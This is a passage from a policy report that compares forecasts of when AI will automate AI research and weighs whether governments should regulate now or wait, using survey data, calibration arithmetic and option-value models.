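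Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A sensible company whose researchers became more productive would give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend multiplies the overall pace by 1.24.

This would change the estimate less than it might seem, because dividing a doubled pace by 1.24 still leaves a factor of 1.6 for AI, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses. Tadepalli expects AI and extra computing power to be about equally important, which would make each worth about 1.4x. If every further doubling of computing power had the same 1.24x effect, Anthropic would need about three times its trend level to get 1.4x. It may have that much, but outsiders cannot tell. The split matters for later progress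 because a company will eventually run out of chips to move to experiments, while AI's contribution could keep growing.

The next objection is that the uplift needed to explain METR's result is implausible. In Tadepalli's earlier explainer, AI could account for a speed-up of about 1.6x only if it made each researcher seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a company with that much uplift would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. This fits a rule under which making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people, because large teams duplicate work. One researcher in 49 with the best models could then do as much as the full staff without them.

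Applying the same rule to OpenAI's survey gives a much lower figure. Giving up 40% of headcount for the best agents implies that the agents make the remaining team worth 1.67 times as many people. The square root of 1.67 is about 1.3, so each person works about 1.3 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, this produces an overall speed-up of only 1.10x to 1.12x, though Tadepalli expects the true uplift was somewhat higher.

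According to Tadepalli, the survey compared the best agents with GPT-5.2, so the result leaves out whatever help researchers already got from that model. It also covers OpenAI, not Anthropic. Still, it makes a 1.7x speed-up harder to explain through labour alone, because Anthropic's researchers would have to be gaining far more from AI than OpenAI's researchers report.

Google DeepMind's recent Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, even though the company's data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help already determined which company led, Google should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that Google's unreleased models may still be weaker, which limits what can be concluded from the public ones.

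Ege Erdil, whose work on chess software appeared in the previous section, also expects later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50%. The two agreed that these probabilities were not very far apart and that either would justify serious planning.

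Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an economic objection by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the previous section explained, that alone does not rule out takeoff. Their objection is more directly relevant to what happens after SAR than to when SAR arrives.

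### The record of revisions

Since *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later once and then earlier three times. The table shows the median dates given by its two best-known forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change from the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | Later |
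| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Much earlier |

Subtracting one row from another can mislead because the milestones differ. Lifland moved from forecasting an Automated Coder in mid-2030 to forecasting SAR in 2027. SAR is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so he brought automated coding forward by at least two and a half years.

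According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December revision moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the group had improved how it modelled the automation of AI research. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, an author, evidently Kokotajlo, described his own shift as roughly from 2027 to 2029 and said he was eager for real-world data on the size of that early speed-up. METR's report provided such data about ten months later, and the speed-up was much larger than the model had predicted.

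### What a calibrated forecaster should expect

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Such a forecaster should expect the next change to a probability to be zero on average. If next month's evidence will probably raise the probability, with no offsetting chance of lowering it, the forecaster should raise it now.

For example, the hypothetical forecast in the first section's table gave takeoff an 18% chance of beginning in 2027 and a 52% chance of beginning by the end of 2030. If takeoff begins in 2027, the second probability rises to 100%. If it does not, that probability falls to 41.5%, which is the remaining 34 points divided by the 82% chance that takeoff would not begin in 2027. The smaller fall is much more likely than the large rise, so the average of the two outcomes is still 0.18 × 100 + 0.82 × 41.5, or 52%.

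This rule does not apply to medians. In the same example, the forecaster gives an 82% chance to a year without takeoff, which would move the median from 2030 to early 2032. Forecasters can therefore expect their medians to move later in most years, even if they have made no mistake.

The three most recent revisions in the table all moved to earlier dates. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since three tosses of a fair coin land the same way a quarter of the time, but repeated surprises in one direction are still a reason to look for a cause. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In September,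 GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week, roughly her 80th percentile, with more than three months of the year left.

Calibration also limits how much a probability should move. If it starts at p, the squares of all its changes until the answer is known should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a starting point of 50%. A change of 30 percentage points adds 0.09 to that sum, so a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect to make at most about three changes that large before the question is settled. Someone who makes one every few months for years is overreacting to news.

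Medians are too coarse to test properly whether the group overreacts. They do show that Kokotajlo's probability of automated coding before 2029 was above 50% in April 2025, below 50% in December and above 50% again the following April, if we ignore the change of milestone from superhuman coder to Automated Coder. A proper test would need the group's probability of reaching one fixed milestone by one fixed date at every update.

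When a forecast is spread over decades, a modest change in probabilities can move its median by years, so a large swing doesn't prove that the forecaster was careless. In the hypothetical table, the chance that takeoff has begun rises by only 14 percentage points between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Evidence that changed the forecaster's probabilities by that much could move the median by about two years.

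People who treat one revision of a forecast as final can therefore be badly wrong. In November 2025, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* cited Kokotajlo's shift to later dates and declared that AGI was not coming during President Trump's second term and that national policy rested on a myth. Within a year, Kokotajlo had revised his forecast again and thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before that term ended. Marcus may still be right about the date.

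The November forecast could change just as quickly. If the middle of 2027 passes without SAR, most of the scenarios behind the February median will have been wrong, and the forecast dates should move later. Mowshowitz concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

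## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and how to combine them

Most of the forecasts so far come from a small number of people who follow AI research closely and often talk to each other. Surveys and forecasting panels ask far more people, most of whom expect later dates. All the groups in this section answered before METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, so their forecasts don't reflect those findings.

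The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) gives the panel's latest dates. The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can enter, and the Metaculus dates below come from its list of questions as of 26 July 2026. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating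 AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on long interviews with 25 researchers.

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
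| AI experts (FRI) | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters (FRI) | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
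| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI that improves itself with little human help | 26% think it exists already; another 21% expect it within two years |
| 25 researchers (Field and colleagues) | August to September 2025 | AI that automates AI research | No group date; 20 consider it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |

### Why the answers differ by decades

Much of the spread comes from differences in the milestones. FRI asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A Superhuman AI Researcher that was mediocre at law, or that its developer kept for internal use, would not qualify. A panellist could therefore expect AI research to be automated in 2030 and still answer 2050, but only if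 she expected the takeoff afterwards to be slow or confined to a few fields. The Cybernews question set a much lower bar, since a respondent who knew that Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research could reasonably say that self-improving AI exists.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, not only on how its terms are defined. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the people who ran the survey do not know why. At least one of the dates must depend heavily on how the question was worded. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the definition held constant, a change of framing, such as asking for the chance by a given year instead of the year in which the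 chance reaches 50%, can move researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Analysts' choices also affect the result. Each researcher in the AI Impacts survey gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves to get a date for the whole group. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so the resulting year, 2042, is best read as a rough estimate.

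FRI's median forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which news reports can easily omit. The median expert considers arrival before 2100 80% likely and the experts' conditional median is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we interpolate between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The same adjustment lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20%, which is still high enough to matter to a government.

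FRI also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This removes the need for a referee, but experts may take years to agree about a system that is already in use. An earlier FRI question asked what share of the panel would choose a particular description of AI progress, and critics pointed out that the answer is not a probability. If every panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid, the average answer is 30%, but the chance that most of the panel will call it rapid is zero. FRI corrected its report, as the discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* shows. The 2026 question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

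#### Who answers

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. A low response rate need not bias the result, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method. AI Impacts also thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. This is a bigger problem for estimating when takeoff will begin, because those researchers are the most likely to have seen how much AI helps with AI research.

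In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. Company staff may know more, or people who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to work at such companies. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right or how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team found many of them through papers on self-improving AI or other participants' recommendations.

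The interviews are more useful for showing where participants disagree. Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged on what happens after AI can develop AI by itself, which is also where the growth models described earlier diverge.

Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies that build AI capable of AI research to keep it for internal use, mainly because of competitive advantage and the shortage of computing power. One argued that $100,000 of computation might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries, so selling that computation to customers would be wasteful. If the participants who expect this are right, panels of outsiders will base their forecasts on increasingly outdated models. Anthropic's unreleased models already made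 this a problem in 2026.

Asking better-informed people would not remove most of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

#### Whether the forecast includes takeoff

The AI Futures Project's model calculates how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. A survey respondent may do something similar, or may just imagine the progress of the past decade continuing. We can't tell from an answer of 2050 whether the respondent considered a takeoff and found it unlikely or never considered it.

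METR ran a pilot with FRI, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. A large panel could answer the same kind of question before and after reading METR's November findings. Comparing the answers would show how much of the gap between panels' forecasts and the AI Futures Project's comes from different evidence.

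### The forecasting record

Panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such miss is weak evidence of a tendency to underestimate, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

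The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons have done badly too. In spring 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left. (An earlier section used Naam's reading of the chart, which was about four hours.)

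The same experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. The experts' forecasts imply that the horizon would take about eight months to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and then more than three years to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, although both steps are about 1.2 doublings. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply from 2027, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from METR's May figure, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

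The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task has also moved earlier in each AI Impacts survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. As the previous section explained, calibrated forecasters should expect their medians to move later in most years in which the event does not happen, so events must have kept surprising the researchers. FRI's panel has also raised its expectations. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

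Forecasters with short timelines have made mistakes in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours a few months too early. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He may still be right, though almost half of that period has passed without such AI. However, the AI Futures Project's August model underestimated the speed-up from AI.

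The fast forecasters were wrong about time horizons by months, whereas the panel was probably wrong by years. That is a good reason to discount the panel's later dates for similar benchmarks, but a weaker reason to trust the fast forecasters about takeoff, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about how much higher scores help research. Sarma and colleagues note that hardly any AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody has a track record on the question that matters most. Annual surveys such as the one behind Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* are building a track record, but on questions that resolve within a year.

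### Combining the views

To combine these forecasts, a government first needs them to be about the same event. Averaging Metaculus's 2028 for weakly general AI with the experts' 2050 for AGI would give 2039, which isn't a forecast for either event. An official could instead ask each group how likely takeoff is to begin by the end of 2028, or estimate the group's answer.

As an invented example, suppose a fast view gives 80%, a middle view 35% and a slow view 5%. The official weights each forecast by her probability that the view is the right one, then adds up the weighted forecasts. With equal weights, the result is (80 + 35 + 5) / 3, or 40%. If she gives the fast view only 10% and the others 45% each, the result is 0.10 × 80 + 0.45 × 35 + 0.45 × 5, or 26%.

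| Weight of the fast view | Weight of each other view | Chance of takeoff by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 26% |
| 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 15% | 62% |

The near-term figure depends mainly on how much weight the fast view gets. Adding 10 points to that weight, taken equally from the other two views, raises the figure by 6 points, while moving 10 points between the middle and slow views changes it by only 3. Someone who gives the fast view just a 10% chance of being right still gets a 26% chance of takeoff, with 8 points coming from the fast view.

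A weighted average of the probabilities makes sense when one of the views is probably right but we don't know which. If each group has a different piece of the evidence, there is a case for taking the geometric mean of the odds instead. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 4, 0.54 and 0.053. Their geometric mean is 0.48, which is a probability of 33%, compared with 40% from an equally weighted average of the probabilities. The choice of formula matters here, but less than whether a forecast gets a weight of 10% or one third.

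The weights should depend on how well each group has predicted recent progress and whether it has seen the latest evidence, more than on how many people hold each view. Agreement adds little if 1,000 researchers misread a question in the same way, or if forecasters share data and discuss their estimates with each other, as many with short timelines do. Both criteria currently favor giving the panels less weight, although a group with better data can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

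The official should also change the weights as time passes. The chance that 2028 ends without a takeoff is 20% on the fast view, 65% on the middle view and 95% on the slow view. If that happens and the views started with equal weights, the fast view's weight would fall to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.65 + 0.95), or 11%, and the slow view's would rise to 53%. This is another reason the hazard rate in a combined forecast tends to fall after the early years.

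### How wide the combined forecast should be

Toby Ord, whose model of takeoff appeared earlier, thinks the combined forecast should be very wide. *Broad Timelines*, his early 2026 essay for Forethought, argues that the evidence supports neither short timelines nor long ones. Informed people from different fields have looked at the question for years and still disagree. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range has to believe that people who predict other dates are very unlikely to be right, even though they may know things the forecaster doesn't.

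Ord also argues that many of these experts have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, thought at the time that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. Ord thinks that conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but is still a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

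Ord also points to 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that a simple mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years.

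A wide distribution does not justify planning for whichever date officials like best. Ord compares officials who do this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also say it might not erupt.

People who moved their dates earlier in November can accept Ord's reasoning and reply that the evidence has changed. When he wrote, outsiders had no good measurement of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and forecasters' dates depended heavily on their guesses about it. METR has now measured the pace at one leading company and found it much faster than many forecasters expected. These people can argue that disagreement among forecasters who had not seen that result is a poor reason to stay uncertain after seeing it, and that the survey dates of 2042 and 2050 should get little weight until the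 respondents have seen it and answered again. They can also object that someone who follows Ord's approach and treats every disagreement as a reason for a wide forecast may never narrow it, even when the event is close.

This is a strong argument for giving less weight to older surveys, but it doesn't justify ignoring the slower views. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both studied METR's findings and still expect later dates than the AI Futures Project does. They can't settle the disagreement by examining the evidence more closely, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's report can narrow the range of dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher much more than it narrows Ord's range, because his forecast is about changes to the whole world.

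The invented example illustrates how far such evidence might move a cautious official. Suppose she first gives the fast view a weight of 10% and the middle and slow views 45% each. She then judges that METR's result was twice as likely under the fast view as under the middle view, and four times as likely as under the slow view. The weights become 23%, 51% and 26%, and the chance of takeoff by the end of 2028 rises from 26% to 38%. She should now be considerably more worried about an early takeoff, but she also has to plan for the 62% chance that takeoff won't have begun by then.

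## Regulate now or wait for more information

An official who puts the chance of takeoff by the end of 2028 at 38% still has good reasons to wait before she regulates. By her own estimate, takeoff probably won't happen by then. If she regulates now and the rules are bad, they will burden developers and their customers through 2028, and she might have written better ones with another year's evidence.

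### The case for waiting

Early rules can regulate the wrong thing. *A Moving Target*, by Leicht, describes how the European Union's AI Act kept falling behind the technology while legislators were still writing it. They began by regulating finished AI systems. When general-purpose models became dominant, they added late provisions that included thresholds on training computation and duties before release. Developers then found that letting models reason for longer after training brought large gains. This made the thresholds a poor guide to capability, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have had similar trouble within a year.

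Leicht was writing in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He was glad the moratorium had failed, but admitted that if the government asked him for the ideal AI policy, he could not give a strong answer. He did not know whether rules should apply to models, to the systems built from them or to the companies, or whether the rules should set conditions in advance or rely on incentives after the fact.

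Rules can also discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a legal change that threatened to extend product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, and some of the lost implants might have been unsafe. Still, a fall that large suggests that uncertainty about liability can discourage a lot of useful work. A poorly designed AI rule could hold back drug discovery and also safety research, since safety researchers need large models for their experiments.

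A bad rule does more harm if it is hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a rule that would impose the same cost on new competitors, and a legislature that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) notes that large technology companies often ask for regulation because it reduces their legal risk. Neither Rinehart nor Leicht estimates how often governments correct bad technology laws, although that frequency matters a great deal.

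Existing rules would still apply to AI if governments waited to pass new ones. Rinehart counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recall powers and many court cases on algorithmic discrimination. These tools are useful against faulty products and biased hiring systems, but they do much less about an AI that a company uses only internally to build the next one. Takeoff would probably begin with that kind of internal use.

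### Option value

Rinehart's main argument is based on a concept from finance called a real option. A company has a real option when it can either build a factory now or decide next year. Once it builds, it gives up the chance to decide with better information. Rinehart argues that a regulator has a similar option, so any estimate of a new rule's value should subtract what society loses by no longer being able to wait.

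The idea is older than its use in finance. Suppose, for example, that a dam would be worth 10 but would permanently destroy a valley. The valley is worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability, and the government will learn which in a year. The valley's average value is 9, so building the dam now looks better than never building it. But the government could also wait a year, then keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it isn't. The delay would lose 1 in electricity, leaving the dam worth 9. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 9, or 13.5, which is 3.5 more than building at once.

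Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one that year. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) turned it into a rule for business investment: a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Rinehart applies this reasoning to AI with regulation in place of the dam, but the economists who developed it were mostly worried about losing the valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about environmental damage will generally justify "some restriction of the activity". If takeoff is the irreversible step, their argument supports holding back AI development until people understand it better, which a government can hardly do without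 regulation.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a case closer to the one governments face with AI, in which failing to act is the irreversible mistake. If a government controls pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can allow the pollution again. If it does nothing and the lake passes a critical point, later controls will not bring the trout back. Fisher and Hanemann correct an ordinary cost-benefit calculation by taking the value of later information if the government acts now and subtracting its value if the government does not. This difference can favour either choice. A government that has already regulated can relax its rules after good news, but if it has waited, bad news is useful only if there is still time to act.

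#### Irreversibility on both sides

Regulating too early and waiting too long are both mistakes that can be hard to reverse. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that an environmental policy commits society to costs it can't recover, which favours waiting, but the damage it prevents may be permanent, which favours acting now.

One of his models shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A pollutant builds up, the harm from each unit drifts up or down at random, and the government can pay once to end emissions for good. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends paying as soon as the expected benefit covers the cost. In Pindyck's model the government should hold out until the harm is larger than that by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

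γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm should be twice as large as the ordinary analysis requires. With a volatility of 40%, it should be almost four times as large.

This result depends on conditions that takeoff might not meet. In Pindyck's model, the harm changes gradually, so the government can watch it approach the critical level, and the policy stops emissions immediately. AI capability may jump, and new regulations may take years to affect developers. A government that waited for twice the usual evidence could then miss its chance.

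Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more in such analyses than irreversible environmental damage. That supports Rinehart's argument. But Sims thought the finding should be re-examined for cases where policy can avoid a tipping point, and takeoff resembles a tipping point more than a slow build-up of pollution. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for keeping options open fails when people are very unwilling to accept lower consumption in one year in exchange for more in another.

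### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is still easy to change, but society does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, laying out a city around trams in 1910 would have cost much less than rebuilding it around them today, but few people in 1910 could have foreseen the traffic jams that cars would cause.

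Rinehart and Leicht stress the first half of the dilemma, and people who want early rules stress the second. With most technologies, governments have decades between the two stages. If takeoff is fast, AI could go from easy to steer to very hard to steer within a year or two, and much of the learning would have to happen in that time too. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This applies to rules as much as to technologies, so it doesn't automatically favour either side.

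### What the argument for waiting needs

Waiting to regulate takeoff has option value because the government may be able to choose rules later with more information. This justifies waiting only if the harm does not arrive before the government acts, useful information comes in time, and an early rule would be harder to undo than the harm.

The harm could come while regulators wait, and since the hazard rate is probably highest in the next few years, the first year of waiting may be the most dangerous. Leicht accepts that warning may come too late. Officials could watch how companies use their chips, but the same chips serve many purposes, and nobody could have foreseen reasoning models from public data on them. Officials could instead wait for effects on jobs or economic growth, but a small gain in capability might let AI contribute to its own improvement on a large scale, and this would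 happen before the quarterly growth figures came out.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information would also improve the rule. METR's November report moved some forecasts by years, but it did little to settle whether a law should cover models, systems or companies. Such news makes a decision more urgent but no easier. Other evidence, such as a year of experience with outside evaluators inside AI companies, could improve a rule even if it didn't help predict when takeoff will begin. Officials who say they are waiting for more information should be able to say which decision it will help them make.

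Leicht's essay is a small test of how quickly a rule would have gone out of date. In July 2025 he thought AI was heading towards agents that work on their own for long periods, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and strongest at first in fields such as software engineering. He warned that such snapshots were unreliable. More than a year later, this one still describes the leading systems fairly well, so a rule based on it would still mostly fit them. But this is only one case, and later snapshots may not last as long, since methods could change faster if AI speeds up research.

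Whether a rule is harder to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent depends on the particular rule and the particular harm. A legislature can easily repeal a duty to report large training runs, but a ban on a type of model could drive researchers abroad permanently. Similarly, a society can recover from a wave of AI-assisted fraud, but it might never recover from losing control of a very capable AI. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the proposed rule is drastic and the harm is modest. Most of the disagreement is about proposals that fall between that case and its opposite, a mild rule meant to prevent a severe harm.

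### A threshold for starting early

A simple inequality shows how large the risk of an early takeoff has to be before a government should start at once. Let q be the chance that takeoff falls in the period when only an early start would have helped. Let D be the loss that a working regime would avert, C the extra cost of a badly designed early regime, and w the chance that an early regime is badly designed. Starting now gains D with probability q and costs C with probability w, so the government should start now if

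qD > wC

The threshold for q is therefore wC/D. If D is 20, C is 1 and w is 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/20, or 3%. Even a government that expects to write a bad rule should start at once if the chance that waiting would ruin its plans is above 3%. In the first section's invented forecast, q was 11% for a one-year wait. The next section explains how to calculate q.

| Change to the example | Threshold for q |
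|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Bad design is almost certain (w = 0.9) | 4.5% |
| The regime averts a quarter as much (D = 5) | 12% |
| A bad regime costs five times as much (C = 5) | 15% |
| The regime averts a tenth as much (D = 2) | 30% |
| The regime averts almost nothing (D = 0.5) | Above 100%, so an early start is never worthwhile |

The answer depends much more on D than on how likely officials are to make a mistake. D can be small either because takeoff would do little harm or because the regime would prevent little of that harm. Someone who fears extinction but thinks companies would evade any rule should therefore use a low D, and so should someone who thinks the rule would work but expects takeoff to go well.

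Much of D may depend on how much safety researchers could achieve in the time a rule gives them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this using judgements from the AI Futures Project. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly risk of catastrophe every 2.9 months, reducing it to about 6% of its starting level after a year. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the risk after a year would still be 75% of its starting level. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan stresses that a regulator has to write the rules before finding out.

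#### When a bad rule blocks a good one

The inequality above favors early action because it assumes that even a badly designed regime averts the full loss. If a bad regime averts nothing, starting early gains D only when the design is good, and the condition becomes q(1 − w)D > wC. The threshold in the example then rises from 3% to 7.5%.

A bad early rule could also get in the way of a better one. Suppose there is a chance p that takeoff comes late enough for a regime started after the wait to work, and a chance s that a bad early regime would stop the government from introducing it. An early start then carries an additional expected loss of w × s × p × D, and the threshold is

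q = w/(1 − w) × (C/D + sp)

With w at 0.6 and p at 40%, a 10% chance of blocking the better rule raises the threshold to 13.5%, and a 25% chance raises it to 22.5%. At q = 11%, the government should wait in both cases. It should start now only if the chance of blocking the better rule is below about 6%.

In this version, high stakes alone no longer justify regulating now. However large D becomes, the threshold can't fall below w/(1 − w) × sp, which is 15% when s is 25%. This is because a catastrophe would be just as bad if it came later, with a useless rule in force. People who argue that the stakes are too high to wait must therefore also show that an early rule would be easy to replace. An expiry date might help, because it would force the legislature to return to the subject.

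Early regulation could instead make a good later rule more likely. Officials who have spent a year running a mediocre regime may know much better what to put in the next one, and they will have staff and contacts that a government starting from nothing lacks. If so, the threshold falls again.

### Does waiting teach anything?

Two economic models reach opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. They differ mainly in how people learn about the harm. Both concern how AI spreads through the economy rather than when to regulate it, but they show what a government has to believe about how it will learn of the harm before it decides to wait.

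Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched to it by then cannot switch back. A sector should adopt when its gain this year exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

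where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half, so their product starts at 0.5% a year. The damage is one to five times the sector's output. People become more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, and μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption should start slowly and speed up later, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the new technology improves 2.6% a year and in almost 60 years if it improves 3.8% a year.

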